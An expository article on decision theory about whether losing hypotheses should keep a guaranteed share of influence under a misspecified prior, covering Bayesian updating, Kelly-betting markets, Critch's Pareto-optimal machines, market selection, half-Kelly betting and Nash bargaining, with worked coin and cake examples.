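# Preserving minority hypotheses as a hedge against a misspecified prior

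## Hypotheses as subagents, and what it means for all of them to be wrong

In decision theory and statistics, preserving minority hypotheses means letting a hypothesis keep some influence even after its rivals have predicted better. A forecaster usually has several hypotheses about how the world behaves and must decide how much influence to give each. The standard method is performance weighting, which sets influence by past predictive success. One hypothesis soon holds nearly all the influence, which is good if that hypothesis is true. But every hypothesis on the list may be false, including the one with the best record, and this raises the question of how much influence the others should keep.

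Statisticians and decision theorists have proposed several answers. Some weight each hypothesis by how well it has predicted. Others guarantee each one a minimum weight however badly it has predicted, or try to find the weights that make the combined prediction best. Still others leave the weights alone and hedge when they choose an action.

A hypothesis, in this debate, is a complete way of assigning probabilities to what the agent will observe. We can think of each hypothesis as a subagent whose influence is its weight in the agent's combined prediction or choice of action.

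### The basic quantities

Suppose an agent is watching coin flips and has two hypotheses. The first gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every flip, and the second gives it 0.1. The agent's prior is the weight it puts on each hypothesis before seeing any data, here 0.5 each. A blend is a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. With these weights, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

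The posterior is the set of weights after the data arrive. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If the coin lands heads, the products are 0.30 and 0.05, and the posterior weights are 6/7 and 1/7. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) explains that the agent predicts the next observation by averaging the hypotheses' predictions again, this time with the posterior weights. The probability of heads on the second flip is 37/70, about 53 percent.

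The log loss of a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. On that first head, the first hypothesis has a log loss of 0.51 nats and the second has 2.30. The difference, 1.79, is the natural logarithm of 6, the factor by which the odds between the hypotheses moved. In general, a hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times e raised to minus its total log loss, so Bayesian updating is performance weighting with log loss as the measure of performance.

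KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares a prediction with the truth instead of with one outcome. It is the expected extra log loss per observation from predicting with one distribution when another is true. For two outcomes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives it as

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is here the true probability of heads and q the predicted one. The order matters, because swapping p and q generally changes the answer. Say the coin really lands heads 40 percent of the time. The first hypothesis then has a divergence of 0.08 nats per flip and the second 0.31. Both are false, but the first is the best single predictor on the list.

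### Betting for influence

We can also describe Bayesian updating in terms of money, by replacing the two hypotheses with two bettors who hold 100 dollars each. Both can bet on either side of the coin at even odds, and each divides all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their belief. The first puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. The second puts 10 on heads and 90 on tails, a net bet of 80 on tails, and then the coin lands heads.

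| Dollars | First bettor (heads 60%) | Second bettor (heads 10%) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flip | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Placed on heads | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Placed on tails | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| After one head | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Placed on heads, second flip | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Placed on tails, second flip | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The bettors now hold money in the ratio 6 to 1, the same as the posterior odds, although neither has changed their mind about the coin.

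A third bettor has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. This bettor therefore gives heads a probability of 35 percent, the average of theirs, and bets 70 dollars on heads and 130 on tails. After the coin lands heads, the third bettor has 140 dollars, updates by Bayes' theorem to a probability of 37/70 for heads, and makes a net bet of 8 dollars on heads. The first two bettors together make the same net bet, with 74 dollars on heads and 66 on tails. An observer who sees only the bets can't distinguish one Bayesian with two hypotheses from two bettors who pool their money and never change their beliefs.

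In this version the pair lose 60 dollars to whoever offered the odds, which makes the comparison slightly less clear. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) has the bettors trade only with one another. They follow the Kelly rule, which means staking whatever maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between parties, leads to the same stakes. The price at which all bets are matched is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 0.35 for our two bettors. After a head, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by that bettor's probability of heads and divided by the price, so the first ends with about 171 dollars and the second with about 29. The total is still 200 dollars and the ratio is still 6 to 1. The calculation matches Bayes' theorem term by term, with each bettor's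 share of the wealth as the prior, the bettor's probability of heads as the likelihood, and the price as the overall probability of heads.

The proof covers any number of bettors. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 bettors who started with equal money and held fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, wealth was concentrated among bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds, and its distribution matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior. The result requires bettors to take the price as given, without trying to learn from it, and to stake the full Kelly amount. If they stake only a fraction of it, as in the popular half-Kelly rule, wealth stays more evenly spread.

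So letting hypotheses bet for influence is the same as Bayesian updating. Guaranteeing a minority hypothesis a share of influence would therefore transfer wealth to a bettor that keeps losing.

### When no hypothesis is true

The best results in Bayesian theory assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this assumption realizability, meaning that the process that generates the observations has nonzero prior probability. A prior that gives the true process zero probability is misspecified. Updating on more data cannot fix this, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that a Bayesian agent can come to know the truth only if it already partly believes it.

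Statisticians distinguish three settings, which take their names from M, the list of models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows, after the textbook by Bernardo and Smith:

- M-closed: the true process is on the list, although the agent does not know which entry it is.
- M-complete: the true process is not on the list. The agent has a fuller model that it actually believes, but works with the list because the list is easier to compute with or to explain.
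- M-open: the agent knows that the true process is not on the list and cannot write it down, for want of time, expertise or computing power.

With our coin, the setting is M-closed if the chance of heads is either 60 or 10 percent. An engineer who has a detailed model of the flipping machine but uses the two round numbers for convenience is in the M-complete setting. Someone who is sure that neither number is right but has no better model is in the M-open setting. The case for protecting minority hypotheses applies mostly to the M-open setting, since the engineer could go back to the detailed model.

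Adding hypotheses to the list can fix a particular omission but may still leave out the truth. For a coin, the agent can include every probability of heads from 0 to 1, which covers the 40 percent case. That list still omits coins whose flips depend on earlier flips, and most subjects are harder to model than coins. Gelman and Shalizi write that in social science they have never seen a model that came close to the complete truth, and that however many specifications they think of, there are always others. They are also skeptical of adding a catch-all entry for "none of the above". The agent would need to know how probable the data are under that entry, and it has no clear way to work this out. Even if it could, the entry would generally have a large effect on the other weights.

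### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false

When the prior is misspecified, Bayesian updating still moves weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted best. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the list of hypotheses, the prior and the true process. Later authors describe that set using KL divergence. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) gives a version for a finite list and independent observations, in which beliefs converge to the hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the truth. If a single hypothesis is closest, and the prior gives it some weight, its posterior probability goes to one.

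In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 6, and each tail multiplies them by 4/9. If the true chance of heads is 40 percent, a typical run of 20 flips has 8 heads, which brings the odds to about 100 to 1. After 100 flips with 40 heads, the odds are about ten billion to 1. Gelman and Shalizi state that, in general, a hypothesis loses weight exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence and the lowest divergence on the list. Here the gap is 0.23 nats, so the second hypothesis loses about a fifth of its weight with every flip.

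This certainty is not evidence that the first hypothesis is true. Suppose 1,000 flips give 400 heads. The first hypothesis predicts 600, give or take about 15, so the data are some 13 standard deviations away and any ordinary test of fit would reject the hypothesis. Yet the posterior odds in its favour are about 10^100 to one, because posterior odds only compare the hypotheses with each other. The agent also gets no warning that its model is wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* points out that chance can account for any finite run of data, however surprising, so Bayes' rule always returns a well-defined answer and the agent never drops its model. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the statistician has to check the model against the data by some means other than updating.

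Berk's result holds generically, but exceptions are easy to construct. If two hypotheses tie for closest, the posterior need not settle. Our two hypotheses tie when the true chance of heads is about 31 percent. The odds then drift at random, and the agent keeps switching between long stretches of being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. Larger families of hypotheses also require more careful conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumption about the prior is not enough. Still, the basic pattern is robust. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) established it for infinite-dimensional models, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) for observations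 that depend on one another. Shalizi came to his proof through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing replicators and their likelihood is their fitness.

The "closest" hypothesis, the one with the lowest KL divergence, is closest only in the sense that it has the lowest long-run log loss of any single hypothesis on the list. It can still be badly wrong about the quantity the user cares about, as Gelman and Shalizi warn, and it may not predict best on other measures. A blend of hypotheses may also beat it on log loss. In the coin example, weights of 60 and 40 percent produce a prediction of exactly 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, which is the truth. The truth therefore lies in the convex hull of the hypotheses, or more simply within their span. Bayesian updating instead converges on the first hypothesis alone, which adds an average of 0.08 nats of log loss to every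 later flip. Yao and colleagues criticize Bayesian model averaging for the same reason, since it ends up selecting one model in the M-open and M-complete settings. They recommend stacking, which chooses the weights so that the blend best predicts held-out data.

### Influence over predictions and influence over actions

So far, a hypothesis's influence has meant its weight in a prediction. How much that weight affects an agent's actions depends on how the agent makes decisions. After the first head, the second hypothesis has a weight of 1/7, which lowers the predicted chance of heads from 60 to 53 percent. Suppose the agent has 140 dollars and can bet at even odds. If it maximizes expected winnings, it stakes all 140 on heads, just as it would if the second hypothesis had no weight. If it instead divides its money between heads and tails in proportion to its belief in each, the second hypothesis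 reduces its net bet on heads from 28 dollars to 8.

Conversely, a hypothesis that hardly affects the agent's forecasts can determine what it does. Suppose the second hypothesis has a weight of only 1 percent, and an action gains 5 dollars if the first hypothesis is right and loses 1,000 if the second is. The expected loss is about 5 dollars, so the agent declines.

The theory also gives much stronger guarantees for predictions than for actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian agent's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. For the coin, this bound is 0.69 nats over any number of flips, whether or not either hypothesis is true. They know of no such guarantee for actions. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable process. Its predictions have bounded loss relative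 to any computable predictor, but the existing proofs that it chooses good actions all assume that its prior covers the real environment.

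## The case for letting the track record decide influence

Supporters of performance weighting claim that an agent who follows the track record will do nearly as well as its best hypothesis, without knowing in advance which one that is. This claim does not require any of the hypotheses to be true. For predictions scored by log loss, the bound at the end of the previous section guarantees it. Supporters can also point out that parties who disagree would choose this rule, and that competitive markets often apply it without anyone deciding to.

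### A bound that holds on every sequence

The Bayesian blend gives a whole sequence of observations a probability equal to the weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual hypotheses give it. None of the terms in that sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For a hypothesis h with prior weight w, and a sequence x,

P(x) ≥ w × P_h(x).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the predictions made along the way, so minus its logarithm is the total log loss. If we take minus the logarithm of both sides, the inequality reverses and becomes

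L ≤ L_h + ln(1/w),

where L is the total log loss of the blend and L_h is that of the hypothesis. This derivation, which *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out, works for every hypothesis on the list and therefore for the best single predictor.

The bound applies to the total loss, however long the sequence. If the best single predictor started with a prior weight of 1/100, the agent's total log loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 observations this is at most about 0.0046 nats each, and over a million it is negligible. An agent that divides its prior equally among a million hypotheses will lose at most about 13.8 nats more than the best of them, so an agent that worries about having the wrong hypotheses can add many more at little risk.

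Beygelzimer and colleagues use conservation of money to prove the same bound for their market of bettors. If the market price had a much higher total log loss than one of the bettors, that bettor would have won more money than the market contains. The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them to maximize the market's log loss.

We can check the bound using the coin example from the previous section. The table shows the total log loss after 100 flips with 40 heads.

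| Predictor | Total log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent hypothesis | 98.4 |
| 60 percent hypothesis | 75.4 |
| Bayesian blend, starting from equal weights | 76.1 |
| Blend with weights fixed at 60 and 40 percent | 67.3 |

Both hypotheses are false, yet the Bayesian blend finishes only 0.7 nats behind the better one, as the bound requires. The fact that every hypothesis on the list is wrong is therefore not an objection to performance weighting. A critic has to show that some other way of setting the weights would beat the best single predictor by enough to matter.

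Such a gain is possible, since the fixed blend in the last row of the table beats the 60 percent hypothesis by 8.1 nats. *Soft-Bayes* (2019), which studies how to combine forecasts under log loss, measures its method against the best fixed blend, which it notes is a more demanding standard than the best single expert. Its reason is that often no single expert predicts well in every period, and one bad prediction can add a very large loss. But we could choose the weights of 60 and 40 percent only because we knew the true chance of heads. An agent that didn't know it would have to learn the weights from the data, whereas the Bayesian guarantee holds without that knowledge.

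The guarantee depends on the scoring method. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes mixability, the property a loss function must have for the learner to always find a prediction that keeps it this close to the best expert. Log loss has this property, but some other measures of error do not, so we cannot assume that the figure of 4.6 nats applies to them.

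### What parties with different beliefs would agree to

The bound does not cover actions, but a related argument does, based on what disagreeing parties would accept. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) consider two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. The parties could be people, companies or states, and each has its own prior and utility function. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges the policies by its own prior.

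When the parties share the same beliefs, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi applies, and the machine can maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with weights that never change. When their beliefs differ, the weights have to move. After observations o, a Pareto-optimal machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' initial priorities, and P₁(o) is the probability of the observations under the first party's prior, given the machine's earlier actions. E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility under its own updated beliefs. Each party's priority is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what happened, as in Bayes' theorem, so the machine increasingly serves the party that predicted better.

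Both papers use the example of a cake that Alice and Bob will share. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake. A machine will see the cake and then divide it.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal priority and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's priority is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so after rescaling, their priorities are 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives the weighted sum of utilities for each choice.

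| Choice after a red cake | Priorities stay equal | Priorities shift to 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

With equal priorities, the machine always splits the cake, and each party gets 20. With shifting priorities, it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Before the cake arrives, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed priorities can match it, because at least one party would always expect less than 27.

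The machine does not settle every disagreement this way. If Alice were 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, a red cake would shift the priorities only to 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake would then be worth 18 and splitting it would be worth 20, so neither would have wanted the bet.

The proof treats the two parties as one imaginary agent. The machine can choose at random between policies before it starts, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex set. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expectations for some pair of weights. That sum is also the expected utility of a single agent who thinks a coin toss, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, has decided between two worlds. In one, Alice is right about the facts and her goals are the ones to pursue, and in the other the same is true of Bob. Such an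 agent does best by updating on what it sees, and this updating changes the weights.

The theorem gives a strong reason not to protect the loser, because the loser would have agreed to the rule in advance. However, it provides no evidence that the machine's decisions will be good. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they base this on incompatible priors. One person with a whole cake gets 30, while two people with half each get 40 between them, so the bet yields 10 less in total than a split, whatever the colour. If red and green are equally likely, each party gets 15 on average from the bet instead of 20. Both do worse on average than under a split whenever the true chance of red is between one third and two thirds. The theorem doesn't require either prior to be near the truth, and the machine rewards a party for predicting better than the other, even if both predict badly.

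The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind. Critch notes that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, because Alice would then want to learn from him and might give up some priority in exchange. Pareto optimality does not determine the starting priorities. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would be unlikely to agree to it. Critch and Russell add that, in practice, the parties must remain willing to honour the agreement after the bets have gone against one of them.

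Unlike Alice and Bob, hypotheses inside one agent normally share a utility function, and the formula above is then just expected utility under the Bayesian posterior. The corresponding result is the complete class theorem, which Demski (2018) presents alongside Critch's in *Complete Class*. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, when there are finitely many possible worlds and actions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior. One of Demski's examples has two worlds and three options. The first option is a hedge, worth 2 in both worlds. The second is worth 10 in the first world and 1 in the second, and the third is the reverse. Tossing a fair coin between the second and third options gives an expected 5.5 in either world, so nobody should choose the hedge, whatever their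 prior.

The theorem implies that if an agent departs from Bayes' rule to protect losing hypotheses, it may end up with a policy that is worse under every hypothesis it has, including the ones it meant to protect.

How much this matters depends on whether one of the listed hypotheses is true, as an investment version of the cake example shows. Suppose an investor gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under the first, asset A pays 30, asset B pays nothing, and a signal has a 90 percent chance of being red. Under the second, B pays 30, A pays nothing, and the signal has a 90 percent chance of being green. A mixed fund pays 20 in either case. Buying A after red and B after green has an expected payoff of 27 under both hypotheses. If one of them is true, the gain over the mixed fund is real, unlike the gain that Alice and Bob expected. But if A is the asset that pays and the signal is only a coin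 toss, following the signal earns 15 on average, less than the mixed fund pays. Neither hypothesis allows for an uninformative signal, so a policy can be admissible with respect to the list and still do badly.

### Selection by wealth in markets

Economists have long argued that real markets, like the market of bettors in the previous section, come to reflect the beliefs of the best forecasters. If this market selection hypothesis is right, markets do performance weighting on their own.

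Blume and Eas­ley showed in 1992 that the hypothesis that markets favour accurate traders holds only under certain conditions. If traders all save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the traders who prosper most need not be the most accurate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are driven out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation a trader's survival depends entirely on patience and beliefs. This result covers economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome.

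Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that traders with different fixed beliefs about a repeated random event disagree about which infinite sequences can occur. Someone who thinks a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time gives zero probability to all the sequences in which the long-run frequency of heads is 40 percent. That trader will therefore sell everything they would own in those sequences to get more in the others. If one trader is right, only that trader has anything left in the sequence that happens.

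Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine patience and accuracy in a single survival index for the case of independent events. A trader's index is the logarithm of their discount factor, which measures how much they value consumption next period relative to now, minus the KL divergence of their beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. Suppose the true chance of an event is 55 percent. A trader who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 percent but has a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of −0.046. The second trader eventually takes over the market because their greater patience outweighs their error. Attitudes to risk do not affect survival in these economies.

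The favourable results assume that at least one trader's beliefs are correctly specified. Sandroni's economy includes traders with correct expectations, and Blume and Easley's 2006 result favours Bayesians whose prior includes the true process. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, wealth moves between equally patient traders just as it did between the Kelly bettors. If exactly one trader is right, that trader's share of the wealth approaches one and prices converge to the true probabilities. If no trader is right, prices converge to the belief of the trader whose belief is closest to the truth. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* objects that selecting one trader loses any accuracy from balancing opposite biases.

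Even with a correct trader present, selection can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Well-informed traders respond sensibly by consuming more now and saving less, so they eventually disappear. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, also gave a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, which stated a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish when patience varies and traders learn. The market results therefore support performance weighting best in the M-closed setting, where few people would dispute it.

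### Incentives for the losing side

In Critch's scheme, parties stake their influence over future decisions. Demski contrasts this with futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson with the motto "vote on values, but bet beliefs". Under futarchy, people who bet badly lose money but keep an equal vote on the group's goals, which is a kind of guaranteed share of influence. Critch's theorem implies that all the parties could expect to do better if they bet their votes too. Demski calls betting votes rather harsh, because a party with unusual goals and poor forecasts may lose all say in what happens.

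He also defends it with what he calls the "libertarian" argument: if a party wants to bet away its influence, who are the others to stop it? A rule against doing so would give parties a reason to look for ways round it. Giving free credit to those who have lost everything would also make parties' bets a poorer guide to what is true, because parties that expect a rescue have less reason to bet sensibly.

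Total ruin may also be rarer than it sounds. Demski expects sensible parties not to bet everything, and Bayesian updating likewise takes away all of a hypothesis's weight only if it gave zero probability to something that then happened. After 100 flips with 40 heads, 29 tails in a row would put the 10 percent hypothesis back in the lead. This is less reassuring after a long record, since after 1,000 flips with 400 heads the hypothesis would need 284 tails in a row.

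Demski himself gives a reason to leave every party some influence. A party that gets nothing from the group has no reason to cooperate with it, and may have other ways to affect the outcome. For example, a state that has lost all influence over a shared machine could build its own. Critch and Russell's condition that parties keep honouring the agreement addresses the same danger. Demski does not derive a minimum share from this point, and suggests only that some extension of the theory might capture it.

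These arguments are about people and institutions, and Demski proposes applying lessons from group decisions back to the single agent. Neither the incentive argument nor its counterpoint transfers easily. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 10 percent of the time makes the same forecast whether or not it has a guaranteed share. It cannot become careless because of a guarantee or look for ways around a rule. It also cannot retaliate when its weight falls to zero, because it has no effect except through its weight.

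The incentive argument is somewhat stronger when people supply the hypotheses. In a forecasting team, a member whose model has a guaranteed minimum weight may put less work into improving it. Members could also gain weight by submitting near-copies. If every model gets at least 1 percent, ten versions of the same idea get at least 10 percent. But without the guarantee, a member whose forecasts no longer count may stop sharing what they know.

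## The case for guaranteeing every hypothesis a share of influence

Since a hypothesis cannot retaliate when it loses influence, the case for protecting it has to rest on what the agent gains. The main argument has five premises:

1. The agent's list of hypotheses probably omits the truth.
2. The track record therefore ranks false hypotheses against one another.
3. Performance weighting still gives the top-ranked hypothesis nearly all the influence.
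4. Nothing then corrects the errors of that hypothesis.
5. If the other hypotheses keep a guaranteed share of influence, those errors do less damage.

If all five are true, the agent has a reason to guarantee every hypothesis some influence, however badly it has predicted.

Premises 1 to 3 are the most secure, given Gelman and Shalizi's doubts about complete models and Berk's result on where the posterior concentrates. Premise 1 is weaker where people have designed the process, as with a lottery. The ranking still has some value if premise 2 is true, because in the example of the coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time, the 60 percent hypothesis is closer to the truth than the 10 percent one.

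The same coin illustrates premises 4 and 5. Bayesian updating settles on a 60 percent probability of heads. If the hypothesis that heads has a 10 percent chance were guaranteed a 10 percent share of influence, the prediction would fall to 55 percent. This would cut the expected extra log loss by almost half, from 0.081 to 0.045 nats per flip. But if the true chance of heads were 70 percent, the same share would move the prediction further from the truth.

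Premise 3 doesn't apply to an agent that sets its weights by how well the blend of hypotheses predicts. Premise 4 fails if the agent can limit the damage by hedging when it chooses an action. Premise 5 requires that a hypothesis with a worse record can improve the whole, and that this improvement outweighs any harm the guarantee does. The results of forecasters who weight all their models equally are relevant to premises 2 and 5, because they indicate how useful it is in practice to rank models by past performance.

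### Keeping half the weight on the market

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, interprets the half-Kelly rule, under which a bettor stakes half of the full Kelly amount, as a way of respecting a rival view. In his account, the bettor gives equal weight to the market's view and to an inside view, which comes from their own reasoning. They use half of their money to make Kelly bets on the inside view. They leave the other half unbet, because someone who accepts the market's view sees no advantage in betting at the market price.

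Suppose the bettor has 100 dollars and thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, while the market offers even odds. The table shows what happens to each half of the money if the coin lands heads.

| Dollars | Inside view | Market view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Net bet on heads | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After one head | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Next bet, if the bettor leaves the money there | 12 | 0 | 12 |
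| After the bettor makes the halves equal again | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Next bet, under the half-Kelly rule | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Leaving the money where it is amounts to Bayesian updating, which raises the weight of the inside view from 50 to about 55 percent. The half-Kelly bettor instead moves 5 dollars from the inside view to the market view. Garrabrant calls this transfer a subsidy for deferring to the market. The subsidy goes to whichever side has just lost, so after a tail the bettor would move 5 dollars the other way. If the inside view is right, the market receives most of the transfers over time. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, Bayesian updating would favour the inside view by more than 500 million to 1, while the half-Kelly bettor would still weight the two equally.

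Garrabrant does not fully trust his own reasoning or his ability to update the inside view correctly, so he uses the inside view to think and the average of the two views to bet. He tentatively suggests that this policy makes some sense, and does not present it as a theorem.

Bayes' theorem is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it, and a bettor who has miscalculated them may also misjudge what their winnings prove. A fixed weight does not depend on those calculations, which is a good reason to use one. However, the market is a much stronger rival than most minority hypotheses. Its price can reflect information that the bettor lacks, so the bettor can have good reason to defer to it even while winning. The 10 percent hypothesis about our coin has no such independent support. Half-Kelly betting therefore illustrates how a guaranteed share works, but the argument for it does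 not automatically extend to every hypothesis that has fallen behind.

### Not deferring to one confident subagent

Richard Ngo suggests thinking of a person as a coalition of many subagents, each of which understands the world through a different discipline or style of reasoning. One of them might reason about artificial intelligence from first principles and reach a very strong opinion. In Ngo's view, the others should not fully defer to it, just as a room full of people should not hand all their decisions to the most confident expert. A subagent that knows economics could remain sceptical until someone puts the argument in terms that fit what economists know, or offers evidence that outsiders can check, such as predictions made in advance.

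Ngo is also concerned that one subagent may produce a clever, complicated plan that the others cannot criticise in its own terms. He wants the agent to be able to register an objection based on simpler rules of thumb, for example that plans of this kind usually fail. An agent that forces everything into a single model will probably lose some of the considerations that the separate models took into account. He makes an exception for planners that are good enough to work out every consideration. The chess program Stockfish can safely ignore the usual advice about good moves because it calculates so many lines of play, although he notes that even Stockfish has weaknesses against engines based on neural networks. He thinks no agent plans about the real world nearly that precisely.

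This supports premise 4, since a single dominant model may have errors that only a different kind of model would reveal. But Ngo's example is about confidence, which performance weighting does not itself reward. Under Bayesian updating, a subagent with a strong opinion and no track record gains nothing until some of its predictions come true, and it loses more than a cautious subagent would if they fail. Ngo's advice to wait for advance predictions is close to what supporters of performance weighting recommend. He disagrees with them only if he thinks the other subagents should keep their influence even after the confident one has been right many times.

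Critics have replied that an agent can keep several incompatible models without letting them compete for control. For instance, it could store the losing models and consult them when the leading one fails. This would avoid the drawbacks of letting them influence every decision, but the agent would need some way to notice the failure, which Bayesian updating does not provide. Ngo himself says his idea of coalitions needs much more mathematical structure before it can count as a theory.

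### Bargaining over a budget

Nash bargaining can give every hypothesis some influence over the agent's choice. The agent calculates how much each option would give each hypothesis above its disagreement point, then chooses the option with the largest product of gains. It doesn't need to stage a negotiation between the hypotheses. If an option gives even one hypothesis no gain, its product is zero, however much the others gain.

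Suppose a research institute has two hypotheses about the cause of a disease, and must divide its budget between them. We measure the benefit to each hypothesis by the money spent on it, and for now we set both disagreement points at zero. Let x be the fraction that goes to the leading hypothesis, and let w be its bargaining weight. In the weighted version of Nash bargaining, the weights become exponents, so the institute maximises

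x^w (1 − x)^(1 − w).

The logarithm of this expression is w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x). It is highest where its slope is zero, which means that

w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), and therefore x = w.

Bargaining gives each hypothesis a fraction of the budget equal to its bargaining weight. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and one has weight w and receives a fraction x of the budget. If the institute instead maximised the weighted sum wx + (1 − w)(1 − x), it would spend everything on that hypothesis whenever w was above one half. Bargaining protects the minority hypothesis from this outcome, but it may not protect it from a bad track record, depending on where the weights come from.

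If the leading hypothesis has a posterior probability of, say, 0.99, the other gets 1 percent of the budget. This share equals its Bayesian weight, so the bargaining has added no protection. The share will shrink towards zero as the minority hypothesis's record gets worse.

The institute could change this in two ways. It could fix w at one half, whatever the record, and the minority would get 50 percent. Or it could leave w at 0.99 and give the minority a disagreement point of 10 percent of the budget. The minority's gain is then only what it gets above 10 percent, so the institute maximises x^0.99 (0.9 − x)^0.01. The minority gets its 10 percent plus 1 percent of the remaining 90 percent.

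| Weight of the leading hypothesis | Disagreement point of the minority | Minority's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, from the posterior | 0 | 1 percent |
| 0.5, fixed in advance | 0 | 50 percent |
| 0.99, from the posterior | 10 percent | 10.9 percent |

As w approaches 1, the minority's share in the last row falls towards 10 percent but never below it. The protection therefore comes from weights or disagreement points that the track record cannot reduce. If the disagreement point also followed the posterior, a hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent would be assured of only 1 percent of the budget, and the protection would disappear.

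Bargaining does have the separate advantage of removing the waste that comes from simply dividing the money. The earlier bettor has 100 dollars and thinks heads has a probability of 60 percent, but a winning bet now earns only 95 cents per dollar staked. If the bettor puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, they pay the bookmaker's margin on both bets and finish with 117 dollars after a head or 78 after a tail. Nash bargaining between the two outcomes, with weights of 60 and 40 percent and disagreement points of zero, leads to a single bet of about 17.90 dollars on heads. The bettor still finishes with 117 dollars after a head, but now has about 82 after a tail.

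### Geometric UDT

Demski makes a more developed proposal in *Geometric UDT* for a machine that has to learn what people value. The proposal starts from updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent uses its prior to choose a complete policy before it observes anything, then follows it without updating. The policy can specify different actions for different observations, so the agent often behaves just as if it had updated.

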